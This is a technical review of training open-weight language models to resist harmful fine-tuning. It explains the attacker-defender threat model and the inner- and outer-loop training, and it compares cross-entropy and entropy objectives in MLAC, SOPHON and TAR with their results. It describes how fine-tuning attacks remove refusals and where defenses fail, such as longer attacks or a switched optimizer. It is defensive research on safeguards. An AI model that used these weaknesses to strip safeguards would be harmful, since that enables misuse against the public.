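# Outer-loop objectives for training models to resist harmful fine-tuning

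## Training a model against a simulated fine-tuning attack

Tamper-resistance training prepares a language model for the public release of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer simulates an attack by copying the model and training the copy on harmful material for a few dozen steps. The developer then measures the outcome and changes the original model so that the same attack would achieve less. After hundreds of these rounds, an outsider who downloads the model and trains it on harmful material should achieve little, while the model should still be useful to everyone else.

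Developers train models against simulated fine-tuning attacks because ordinary safeguards are shallow. Fine-tuning, the continued training of a finished model on a smaller and more specific dataset, is the usual way to adapt a model to legitimate work, but it just as readily removes a chat model's trained refusals of dangerous requests. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten harmful question-and-answer pairs were enough to do this. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), five of which had a published defense built in. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models while leaving its general abilities largely intact.

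A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, ban abusive customers or withdraw the model. It loses these options once the weights are public. Open-weight models also trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025), so dangerous knowledge in the best models soon reaches downloadable ones. Some developers already simulate a fine-tuning attack to measure the danger. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Tamper-resistance training also simulates the attack, but uses it to train the model to resist.

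### Attacker and defender

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) sets out the threat model that most later work shares. The defender releases weights θ. The attacker has unrestricted access to them and can choose the training data, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps. Only compute limits the attacker, and a typical limit is 500 fine-tuning steps. The threat model excludes attackers with a sizable fraction of the compute used for the original training, because they could train an unprotected model from scratch. It also excludes jailbreaks, which are attacks that work through cleverly worded prompts.

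*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker then sees the released weights and picks a training budget. A defender therefore cannot win by training longer than the attacker, who can always add steps.

Each side also has two goals. The attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent, since a compliant model that writes gibberish is useless. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. The defender needs a model that resists attack and remains capable. Overwriting the weights with random noise would make any model perfectly resistant, and Tamirisa and colleagues use this example to explain why a measure of resistance means nothing without a measure of remaining capability.

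This training also assumes that the defender knows which harm to block and has data that resembles it. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the problem under the name "task blocking", states this assumption openly and compares it to red teaming, in which defenders play the adversary to find weaknesses. The paper also gives a natural standard of success: the attacker should do no better with the released model than with a randomly initialized one.

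### The inner loop and the outer loop

The training procedure nests one optimization inside another. A single round runs as follows.

1. The defender starts from its current weights θ. These usually carry an ordinary safeguard already, such as refusal training.
2. In the inner loop, the defender copies θ and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for K steps, just as an attacker would. The result is a set of attacked weights, θ′ = attack(θ).
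3. The defender evaluates a loss on the attacked weights, using harmful data that the simulated attacker did not train on. This loss is the outer-loop objective, or tamper-resistance loss.
4. The defender evaluates a second loss, the retain loss, on the unattacked weights θ and benign data.
5. In the outer loop, the defender updates θ to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses. It then discards θ′ and begins again.

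Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with 8 billion parameters, to block hazardous knowledge. They used 750 outer rounds, with K = 64 inner steps in each simulated attack. In the biosecurity case, they drew each attack from a pool of six that differed in dataset and learning rate. Their test attacks ran for 500 steps by default, so the method depends on resistance to short attacks carrying over to ones several times as long.

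In symbols, the defender solves

min over θ of  λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here L_TR is the outer-loop objective, and D_TR is the harmful data on which the defender evaluates it. E is the average over the simulated attacks in the pool. L_retain is the retain loss on benign data D_retain, and the two λ's are fixed weights on the two terms. The first term depends on the model after the attack and the second on the model before it. The formula doesn't reward the attacked model for staying competent. It also doesn't require L_TR to be the negative of the loss that the attacker minimizes, so the defender can choose among different outer-loop objectives.

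The two-loop structure comes from meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) describes the standard problem as finding starting weights from which a few updates lead to low loss on a new task. Tamper-resistance training looks for starting weights from which a few updates, or a few hundred, fail to make the model useful for a harmful task.

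An exact outer update needs the gradient of L_TR(attack(θ)) with respect to θ, which depends on how a small change in θ would alter every inner step. Computing it requires second derivatives through all K steps, which takes too much memory and compute for a model with billions of parameters. Defenders therefore usually use a first-order approximation, in which they treat the displacement caused by the attack as a constant, compute the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights θ′, and apply it directly to the starting weights θ.

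The shortcut has a respectable record in ordinary meta-learning, where, as Nichol and colleagues recount, it worked nearly as well as the exact gradient on a standard image-classification benchmark. It is still biased, and *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the bias as irreducible. For the defense setting, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* derives a bound on the relative error of the gradient. With small learning rates, and with L_TR set to the loss on safe answers, the bound is approximately

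η · [ M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train) ]

where η is the learning rate, T_test the length of the real attack and T_train the length of the simulated one. M₋ and M₊ bound the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and G bounds the ratio of their gradients. The bound grows with the length of the real attack even if the rehearsal is equally long, and a shorter rehearsal adds to it. So the guarantee is weakest for long attacks at high learning rates, which are available to any attacker with the weights.

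### Cross-entropy, entropy and the uniform distribution

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary V, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Call this distribution p, and let y be the token that actually comes next. The cross-entropy at that position is

−log p(y)

and the cross-entropy on a dataset is the average of this quantity. It is zero if the model gives the correct token probability 1, and it rises without limit as that probability approaches zero. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful text is lowering exactly this number, the harmful-task cross-entropy.

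Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and the correct token plays no part in it:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v in V

It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token. To find its maximum, compare p with the uniform distribution u, which gives every token the same probability, 1/|V|. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to u, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is

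KL(p‖u) = Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / (1/|V|) ] = Σ p(v) log p(v) + log|V| = log|V| − H(p)

The middle step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Since log|V| is constant, reducing the KL divergence is the same as increasing the entropy. KL divergence is never negative, so entropy cannot exceed log|V|, and it reaches that maximum only when p is uniform. For Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is about 11.76 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms).

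High cross-entropy does not imply high entropy. A model with maximum entropy spreads its probability uniformly over the vocabulary, which fixes the attacker's loss at the level of blind guessing. For Llama 3, that is 11.76 nats, whichever token is correct. An average loss above 11.76 means that the model is doing worse than a blind guess, but it does not determine the model's entropy. Suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability on one wrong token, one part in a billion on the right one, and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens. Its cross-entropy is about 20.7 nats, but its entropy is only about 0.02 nats because it is almost certain of its wrong answer.

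### How researchers measure the outcome

Losses guide the training, but researchers judge a defense by what the model can do after an attack. For hazardous knowledge, the usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions; Tamirisa and colleagues used a set of 3,668. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the question writers asked about precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks what a malicious user would need. They do not claim that a model with a high score has it, since that model may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps.

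Random guessing yields 25% accuracy, so a defender hopes for post-attack accuracy close to that. Tamirisa and colleagues measured the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 70.5% in biosecurity, 47.8% in chemical security and 46.4% in cybersecurity. A defense can therefore lower accuracy by about 45 points in biosecurity but only a little over 20 in the other two subjects, which makes biosecurity the more informative test.

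Most of these studies measure general capability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it. When the blocked topic is biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues leave out the related MMLU subjects and use accuracy on the rest to measure the capability they want to preserve. The blocked material is called the forget set and the material to preserve the retain set, terms borrowed from machine unlearning research.

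Researchers also send the model harmful requests and report the attack success rate, because multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether a model refuses. *HarmBench* (2024) defines this rate as the percentage of test cases in which an automated classifier judges that the model produced the harmful behavior. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has ordinary refusal training, rose from 14.7% to an average of 72.5% after fine-tuning attacks.

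The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the classifier. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on identical model responses. On the same 520 responses from one Llama 3 model, one evaluator gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, and their results differed on whether that model was safer than a Llama 2 model. Those responses came from prompt-based attacks rather than fine-tuning, but the same problem applies to fine-tuning attacks. Success rates are comparable within a study that uses one evaluator throughout, but much less comparable between studies.

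### What the defender has to choose

Zloczower and colleagues reduce a group of defenses to one template, a standard training loss plus a penalty computed on the weights that a simulated attack produces. The defenses differ mainly in the penalty. It can favor high cross-entropy on the harmful task, as in Henderson and colleagues' Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC) and in SOPHON, a related 2024 method for image models that uses more stable losses. It can also favor high output entropy, as in Tamirisa and colleagues' Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Other versions favor continued refusal, or even the collapse of the attacked model into uselessness.

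The defender must choose both what quantity to score and where along the attack to score it. A simulated attack produces a sequence of model weights, called the attack trajectory, and the defender can evaluate the loss only at the last point or at many points along the way. The defender must also choose the form of the retain loss and its weight relative to the tamper-resistance loss. Published methods tend to differ in several of these choices at once, so a better result for one method does not by itself show that its outer-loop objective was the reason.

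Three questions are in dispute. The first is why some objectives produce a loss plateau, where the attacker's loss stays high and nearly constant for hundreds of steps, while with others the loss starts high and soon falls. Answering it requires separating the effect of the scored quantity from that of everything else in the training. The second is how long a plateau lasts when the attacker trains for longer or in a different way. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review of the field, which found that papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas outside testers could confirm only several hundred. The third is how much benign capability a model loses in becoming resistant, and whether a gentler objective could provide the same protection while preserving more of that capability.

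## Raising the attacker's cross-entropy

The most direct outer-loop objective is the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed. The defender trains the released weights to keep the harmful-task cross-entropy high after the simulated attack:

L_TR(θ′) = −CE(θ′; D_TR) = average of log p(y) over D_TR, with p computed at the attacked weights θ′

Minimizing L_TR maximizes the cross-entropy that the attacker ends up with.

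Cross-entropy measures the simulated attacker's failure directly, while output entropy and preference for refusals are proxies that might miss some of the attacker's progress. The defender tries to raise the same loss that the attacker tries to lower, so any gain for the simulated attacker is a loss for the defender. The method also applies to any attack that has a training loss, whether the model classifies text, predicts tokens or generates images. Because cross-entropy depends on the correct labels, the objective can target one task without affecting other tasks on the same inputs.

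### How MLAC works

Henderson and colleagues designed MLAC for classifiers with two parts. A feature extractor with weights θ turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small prediction head turns those numbers into class probabilities. An attacker who downloads the extractor can attach a new head for a harmful task and train both together. MLAC therefore maintains two heads during training, w_d for the desired task and w_h for the harmful one, as well as a learning rate α_h for the simulated attacker.

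1. The defender picks an attack procedure, such as K steps of the Adam optimizer at learning rate α_h, and draws batches of harmful and desired data.
2. The simulated attacker fine-tunes copies of θ and w_h on the harmful batches. The defender keeps the weights from every step.
3. The defender computes the harmful-task cross-entropy at each step k, written ℓ_k, on a separate harmful batch. It also computes the desired-task cross-entropy ℓ_d on the unattacked model.
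4. The defender updates the extractor to lower ℓ_d and raise the harmful loss, averaged over the attack steps: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ [ ℓ_d − (1/K) Σ ℓ_k ]
5. The defender updates the attacker's starting head and learning rate to *lower* the same harmful loss: (w_h, α_h) ← (w_h, α_h) − η_h ∇ (1/K) Σ ℓ_k
6. The defender updates the desired-task head w_d to lower ℓ_d.

Step 5 keeps the simulated attacker competent. If every attack began with a random head, the attacker would use its few steps to learn the head. The harmful loss would then stay high even if the extractor's features were ideal for the harmful task, and the defender would be rewarded for the attacker's weakness. With step 5, each attack starts from a head and a learning rate that already suit the current features, so the defender can raise the loss only by changing the features.

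The desired-task loss ℓ_d plays the part of the retain loss.

### Flipped labels and calibration

A model can have a high loss on the harmful task and still contain all the information needed to do it. Suppose the task has two classes, and the attacked model gives the correct class a probability of 1% on every example. Its cross-entropy is 4.6 nats, far above the 0.69 nats (log 2) of a coin toss, so the defense scores very well on this objective. But an attacker who swaps the two labels gets a classifier that is right every time.

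Henderson and colleagues close this loophole by calibrating the simulated attacker's outputs before scoring them. Let z_i be the model's logits for example i, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. After each inner step, the defender solves a small optimization problem:

W* = argmax over W of Σ_i log softmax(W z_i)[y_i], with every entry of W between −1 and 1

It then computes the harmful loss on the adjusted logits W* z_i. If the extractor has learned to flip the labels, the best W flips them back and the loss drops, so flipping doesn't improve the defender's objective.

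Calibration also limits the loss. The constraint permits W = 0, which makes all logits zero, gives each class a probability of one half and produces a loss of log 2. The best W does at least as well, so the calibrated loss on the batch used for fitting cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The defender reaches this maximum only when no linear adjustment of the outputs predicts the classes better than chance, so the goal becomes making the attacked model uninformative rather than wrong.

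### The MLAC experiment

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies labeled with each subject's profession and gender. They wanted a model that could classify professions but would resist learning to identify gender. In the original texts, even a randomly initialized model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage that the method could remove. They therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". The pretrained model was BERT-tiny, a very small version of the BERT text encoder, with linear heads.

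They trained the model with MLAC for 50,000 steps and then attacked it. Each attacker received a small sample of labeled biographies and ran 50 fine-tuning trials, using an automated search over the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of frozen layers. The attacker could tune these settings on the same evaluation data that determined the final score, a deliberate bias in the attacker's favor. The researchers repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and data samples. They measured the benefit of starting from the released weights θ rather than random weights θ_r:

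benefit(n) = max_f M( f(θ, D_n) ) − max_f M( f(θ_r, D_n) )

M is performance on the harmful task, D_n is a training set of n examples, and f ranges over the fine-tuning procedures in the search. A successful defense reduces the benefit to zero or below.

MLAC came close to zero at every data size, meaning that the attacked model identified gender about as well as a random model given the same data. Adversarial censoring, which Edwards and Storkey introduced in 2015, had no visible effect. It trains a head to predict the unwanted attribute and changes the features so that this head fails, which is the same as MLAC with K = 0 and no calibration. The current head can fail even when the features still hold the information in a form that brief fine-tuning recovers.

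The number of inner steps mattered most. With 16 inner steps, harmful performance fell close to the random level, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. Calibration helped only modestly in the pooled results for 0, 4 and 16 inner steps, so label flipping, though a real flaw in the objective, doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle in this experiment.

The protected model kept its ability to classify professions. After fine-tuning on a few examples, it outperformed the ordinary BERT-tiny, although the researchers point out that MLAC had already trained on that task. The result supports the direct objective in a favorable setting, with a tiny model, two classes, and an attacker whose data came from the same dataset as the defender's. The researchers left larger models, related but different datasets, and attacks that train small add-on modules to future work.

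### Why the loss can diverge

Because uncalibrated cross-entropy has no upper bound, the tamper-resistance loss L_TR and the weighted sum that the defender minimizes have no lower bound. The defender can keep reducing this sum by making harmful text less likely, even if this reduces benign capability, as long as the weighted retain loss rises more slowly than L_TR falls.

The gradient doesn't slow this down. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of token i is

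∂CE/∂z_i = p_i − 1[i = y]

where 1[i = y] is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. In ordinary training, p(y) approaches 1, every component approaches zero, and learning settles down. A defender pushes the other way. Once the model is nearly certain of a wrong token j, the gradient approaches a vector with +1 at j and −1 at y, and its length stays near √2. The push is as strong on a model that is already hopelessly wrong as on one that is moderately wrong.

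In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) prove that if gradient ascent drives the loss of a simple feedforward network to infinity, its logits also go to infinity. If the inputs to the final layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must then grow without limit. If the inputs are unbounded, the layer's gradients become arbitrarily large during the ascent. Either outcome can destabilize the earlier layers.

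This has happened to language models in research on unlearning, which raises the loss on unwanted data without simulating an attack. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a "catastrophic collapse" in which the model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero and it writes gibberish. The paper attributes the speed to the constant push, which lets each step move the output by a fixed amount. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), the loss on data the model was supposed to keep exploded within tens of steps.

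Both of those runs used gradient ascent alone, and it is less clear how much a retain loss helps. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* reports that adding one lets training settle at a stable point. Garg and colleagues found that weights still grew excessively with a retain loss, at least when they trained small add-on matrices rather than the full model. Tamper-resistance training adds a simulated attack, which pulls p(y) back up before the defender measures the loss. But if the defense succeeds and p(y) stays low after the attack, the outer gradient has the same form as in plain unlearning.

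An unbounded loss also makes the average misleading. Suppose ten tokens of a 100-token harmful passage have a loss of 50 nats each and the other ninety have a loss of 1 nat each. The average is 5.9 nats, which looks like strong protection even though the model predicts most of the passage well. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend looking at the loss token by token, because a defender should want a high loss on all the unwanted tokens, not just a high average.

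### SOPHON's substitutes for cross-entropy

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) also aim to make the attacked model fail, but they replace the cross-entropy loss. They argue that training converges stably only if the gradient shrinks as the defender gets closer to its goal, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy grows with the model's error. For classifiers, they propose two replacement losses, both of which the defender minimizes on the attacked weights.

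The first is inverse cross-entropy (ICE). For an example whose correct class is y, it is

L_ICE = −log(1 − p(y))

averaged over the data. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

∂L_ICE/∂z_y = p(y), and ∂L_ICE/∂z_i = −p_i p(y) / (1 − p(y)) for every other class i

As p(y) falls, the loss approaches its minimum of zero and all the derivatives approach zero too. The table compares the two losses as the defense lowers p(y). The gradient columns give the size of the derivative with respect to the correct class's logit.

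| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy (defender raises it) | Gradient | ICE (defender lowers it) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Unlike raising cross-entropy, ICE gives the defender the largest gradients where the attacked model is still confident and correct, rather than where the attacker has already failed.

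The second replacement is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution (KLU). For C classes, it is

L_KLU = −(1/C) Σ_j log(C · p_j), with ∂L_KLU/∂z_i = p_i − 1/C

Both the loss and its gradient reach zero when every class has probability 1/C. The loss is KL(u‖p) in the notation of the previous section, with the uniform distribution first. Minimizing it differs slightly from maximizing entropy, which is equivalent to minimizing KL(p‖u). Both divergences have the same optimum, but KL(u‖p) grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, whereas KL(p‖u) never exceeds log C.

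ICE needs the correct labels and suppresses only the task that those labels define. In Deng and colleagues' example of face images, ICE with race labels would block racial profiling and could leave other classifications intact. KLU uses no labels, so it suppresses every classification of those images.

ICE and KLU also differ on the label-flipping problem. ICE reaches its minimum whenever the correct class has zero probability, however the rest is distributed. With two classes, this minimum is a perfect label flip. ICE therefore fixes the instability of the direct objective but still rewards confident wrong answers. KLU instead rewards an uninformative model, much as calibration does in MLAC.

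Diffusion models generate images by predicting and removing noise, and their usual loss is the squared error of the predicted noise. Raising that loss causes the same instability. SOPHON instead trains the attacked model to predict zero noise by minimizing the squared size of its prediction. The gradient of this loss also shrinks to zero at the optimum.

### What SOPHON achieved on image models

Deng and colleagues first compared the losses for stability. They show five failed training runs with cross-entropy. In some, the loss became undefined, and in others it jumped abruptly and diverged. Runs with ICE and KLU stayed stable over 4,000 iterations, with shrinking fluctuations, and the researchers saw no instability in more than 200 uses of the two losses. This is good evidence that ICE and KLU are easier to train with. It is weaker evidence about resistance, because five selected failures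 don't show how often cross-entropy fails, or how well a successful cross-entropy run would have withstood an attack.

In the main test, they pretrained an image classifier, CAFormer, on ImageNette, a set of ten easy image classes, and tried to prevent its use on CIFAR-10, which has ten different classes. The defender simulated attacks of 50 steps at a range of learning rates and batch sizes. The defender and the attacker each had half of the CIFAR-10 training data. The actual attacks ran for 20 passes through the attacker's data, or 5,000 steps.

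| Starting point | CIFAR-10 accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 62.7% |
| Original model, all layers fine-tuned | 84.8% |
| SOPHON model, all layers fine-tuned | 15.2% |
| SOPHON model, new final layer, all layers fine-tuned | 13.3% |
| SOPHON model, new final layer, only that layer fine-tuned | 10.4% |

Random guessing gives 10%, so the attacker would have done far better by training from scratch. Accuracy on the original task fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%. Post-attack accuracy stayed between 8.8% and 19.6% with four other restricted datasets, and was at most 18% with four other network designs. The diffusion model also resisted, ending with a clearly higher error on face images than a model trained from scratch.

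The simulated attack was again essential. Deng and colleagues also tested non-transferable learning, an earlier method that makes the released model fail on restricted data but doesn't simulate fine-tuning. Attackers who fine-tuned all layers of that model reached 84% to 87%, no worse than with an unprotected model.

Resistance weakened when the attacker changed the optimizer and trained for longer. With three of the five optimizers tested, accuracy began to rise toward the end of the 20 passes. After 30 more passes, it averaged 49.8%, 78.8% and 75.6%, though the first figure varied greatly between runs. The two higher figures exceed what the same optimizers achieved from random weights. The researchers count this as a partial success for the attacker, but estimate that it took about ten times the effort of training from scratch.

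Some of the lowest accuracies are also suspicious because they are well below chance. At the two smallest learning rates in one test, the attacked SOPHON model scored about 1% on ten classes, where random guessing would score about 10%. Avoiding the correct class this reliably requires some information about which class is correct. The accuracy alone doesn't show how much an attacker could recover. If the model merely picks one wrong class per image, the attacker can rule out only that class, but if it consistently ranks the correct class last, the attacker can find the answer by choosing the lowest-ranked class. MLAC's calibration step would have tested for this.

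### The direct objective on a language model

Neither MLAC nor SOPHON was built for a model that chooses among 128,256 tokens, so Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both to Llama-3-8B-Instruct as baselines for TAR. They called the adapted versions MLAC-AR and SOPHON-AR, where AR stands for autoregressive (generating text one token at a time).

For MLAC-AR, Tamirisa and colleagues negated the attacker's next-token cross-entropy. Training diverged across a variety of settings, as the theory would suggest, so they clamped the cross-entropy at log|V|, or 11.76 nats, the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The gradient is zero once the loss passes this limit, which removes the incentive to raise it further. *BLADE* (2026) proves the same property for a clamped entropy loss in unlearning and contrasts it with the unbounded loss of gradient ascent. For SOPHON-AR, Tamirisa and colleagues used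 inverse cross-entropy with SOPHON's alternating suppression and retain updates.

The table gives accuracy on the MMLU subjects to be retained before the attack, and accuracy on the blocked WMDP subject before and after it. The last column is an average over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two subjects.

| Blocked subject | Model | Retained subjects | Blocked subject, before | Blocked subject, after |
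|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | MLAC-AR | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| Chemical security | No defense | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | MLAC-AR | 47.8% | 29.9% | 33.6% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 23.3% | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Cybersecurity | No defense | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| | MLAC-AR | 36.0% | 26.6% | 35.1% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 24.4% | 24.6% | 30.4% |

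SOPHON-AR scores close to the 25% expected from random guessing on everything, including the subjects it was meant to keep, so its low post-attack accuracy doesn't show useful protection. Tamirisa and colleagues say that heavy tuning didn't produce a usable model. MLAC-AR resisted to some degree. In biosecurity, it kept post-attack accuracy 20 points below that of the undefended model, compared with 5 to 9 points for four unlearning methods that don't simulate an attack. But it lost 18 points of general accuracy in biosecurity, 20 in chemical security and 32 in cybersecurity. TAR resisted attacks better and kept more general accuracy than MLAC-AR in all three subjects.

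These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of the loss alone, since the methods also differ in their retain losses and update schemes. Tamirisa and colleagues say that adapting the two baselines required substantial changes, and they mention neither calibration nor a learned learning rate for the attacker when describing MLAC-AR. They also tuned the baselines themselves, which could favor their own method even if they acted in good faith, since researchers usually understand their own method best and spend the most time on it.

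Another of their baselines, Min Posterior, suggests that inverse cross-entropy did not cause SOPHON-AR's collapse on its own. Min Posterior trains the same Llama model with a version of that loss and no simulated attack, skipping tokens to which the model already assigns a lower probability than uniform guessing would. The model kept between 65% and 67% accuracy on the retained subjects, though it had almost no protection against attack. The collapse occurred when Tamirisa and colleagues combined inverse cross-entropy with simulated attacks and SOPHON's update scheme.

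Besides divergence, Tamirisa and colleagues object that the defender learns to raise the loss only in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovers. They observed this even when they clamped the loss to an upper limit.

Sondej and colleagues, who had no reason to favor either loss, give the direct objective a more favorable test. Their method, MUDMAN, also computes the defender's gradient on a copy of the model that has trained on the unwanted data. It rescales that gradient to a constant size and discards every component whose sign conflicts with the gradient that preserves benign performance. These controls address the risks of an unbounded loss by limiting each step and blocking changes that would directly harm benign performance. For each method, the researchers ran an automated search of hundreds of trials with a fixed amount of retraining by the attacker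 in each trial, and rejected trials that raised the retain loss too much.

With those controls, negative cross-entropy performed best in the tests that measured loss on unwanted data after retraining, while negative entropy performed best in the test that measured accuracy on WMDP biosecurity questions. The loss tests favor negative cross-entropy partly by construction, because they measure the quantity that this objective maximizes. The largest model had only about 1 billion parameters. Even so, the experiment shows that negative cross-entropy can be trained stably and can compete with negative entropy when the rest of the method controls its gradients.

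## Maximizing output entropy after the attack

A defender can train the attacked model to be uncertain rather than wrong. The outer-loop objective is then the negative of the model's output entropy on harmful text:

L_TR(θ′) = −(1/N) Σ_t H(p_t)

where p_t is the attacked model's predicted distribution at token position t, and N is the number of positions in the batch. Minimizing this loss pushes the attacked model toward the uniform distribution, much as SOPHON's KL-from-uniform loss does for image classifiers. Tamirisa and colleagues use it in the version of TAR that blocks hazardous knowledge. The simulated attacker still minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, so the two sides no longer optimize the same quantity in opposite directions.

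### The case for scoring uncertainty

Entropy can't exceed log|V|, so the defender can't keep lowering its loss without limit at the expense of benign capability. The push also fades near the maximum. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the logit of token i is

∂H/∂z_i = −p_i (log p_i + H)

When p is uniform, log p_i equals −H for every token, so every derivative of the entropy is zero. Maximizing unclamped cross-entropy, by contrast, produces the largest gradients when the model is already confidently wrong.

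*BLADE* measures how much this matters in another two-loop method, whose inner loop repairs benign performance instead of simulating an attack. Its loss ignores a token once the entropy there exceeds a set fraction of log|V|. In a test of removing memorized book text from Llama 2 7B, the method scored 0.82 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, compared with 0.78 without the cutoff. Replacing entropy with negative cross-entropy, with everything else unchanged, lowered the score to 0.16 because the model lost most of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. This comparison isolates the effect of the loss unusually well, but it rests on one training run per variant, and the cross-entropy had no upper limit like the one Tamirisa and colleagues gave MLAC-AR.

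Entropy also gives the defender a target that doesn't depend on the data. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can predict what a language model would write about a topic it had never seen. They asked a model about invented authors whose biographies it had not been trained on, and GPT-4o judged 74% of the answers to be hallucinations (plausible but false). A randomly initialized model is easier to specify as a target, because its predictions are almost uniform and it has no knowledge to leak. Henderson and colleagues also proposed such a model as the benchmark for a successful defense.

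Yuan and colleagues then compared forgetting losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same type of retain loss. The task was to forget 20 real people. Maximizing entropy scored slightly higher on forgetting than raising cross-entropy (0.93 versus 0.90 out of 1) and preserved much more general ability. Average accuracy on five general benchmarks was 52.9% with entropy and 36.8% with cross-entropy, compared with 56.6% for the original model. The comparison suggests that maximizing entropy does less damage to general ability, but it didn't include a fine-tuning attack, so it doesn't show whether the forgetting is harder to reverse.

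The uniform distribution probably has higher entropy than ignorance requires. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that models show higher entropy on made-up facts than on facts they have learned, and proposes the entropy on made-up facts as the target for unlearning. A model with no information about a person still assigns more probability to names where the grammar calls for one. Training it to guess uniformly also removes its ability to predict ordinary language on that text, which may be one source of damage to benign capability.

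### How TAR blocks hazardous knowledge

TAR begins with an initial safeguard called Random Mapping, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. As a language model reads, it computes a hidden state for each token at each layer, a long list of numbers from which later layers work. Random Mapping assigns a fixed random vector r to each token by hashing the token's identity, and trains the hidden states h to line up with these vectors:

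minimize over θ: average over hazardous text of [ 1 − |cos(h_θ, r)| ] + L_LM(θ; D_retain)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and L_LM is the ordinary cross-entropy on benign text. Because r depends only on the token, the direction of a hidden state perfectly aligned with r would carry no information about the preceding words, and the model needs that information to predict the next word.

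The second phase is the two-loop training, which runs for 750 outer steps with simulated attacks of 64 steps each. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues drew harmful text from biology passages in the Pile, a large public text collection, and from a synthetic biology dataset. They gave the simulated attacker 80% of each source and kept the remaining 20% for scoring, so a model that had learned to be uncertain only about the attacker's training passages would score poorly.

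The six simulated attacks came from three recipes, each at two learning rates. Two recipes fine-tune on one source of harmful text. The third starts with benign text and switches to harmful text at a random point. Tamirisa and colleagues added it after attacks that combined benign and harmful data had broken earlier versions of the defense.

After each simulated attack, the defender computes the tamper-resistance loss, which is the negative entropy of the model's outputs on a held-out batch, using weights from several points in the attack. The defender then adds a retain loss, which combines cross-entropy on benign text with the squared distance between the model's hidden states on that text and those it had before this phase. The tamper-resistance loss has a weight of 4 in biosecurity and 3 in chemical security, while the retain loss has a weight of 1.

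### What high entropy guarantees

The attacker wants the correct token to be likely, and high entropy limits how likely it can be. Let q be the probability of the correct token. The model's uncertainty has two parts, whether the next token is the correct one and, if it isn't, which of the other tokens it is:

H(p) = h(q) + (1 − q) H(r)

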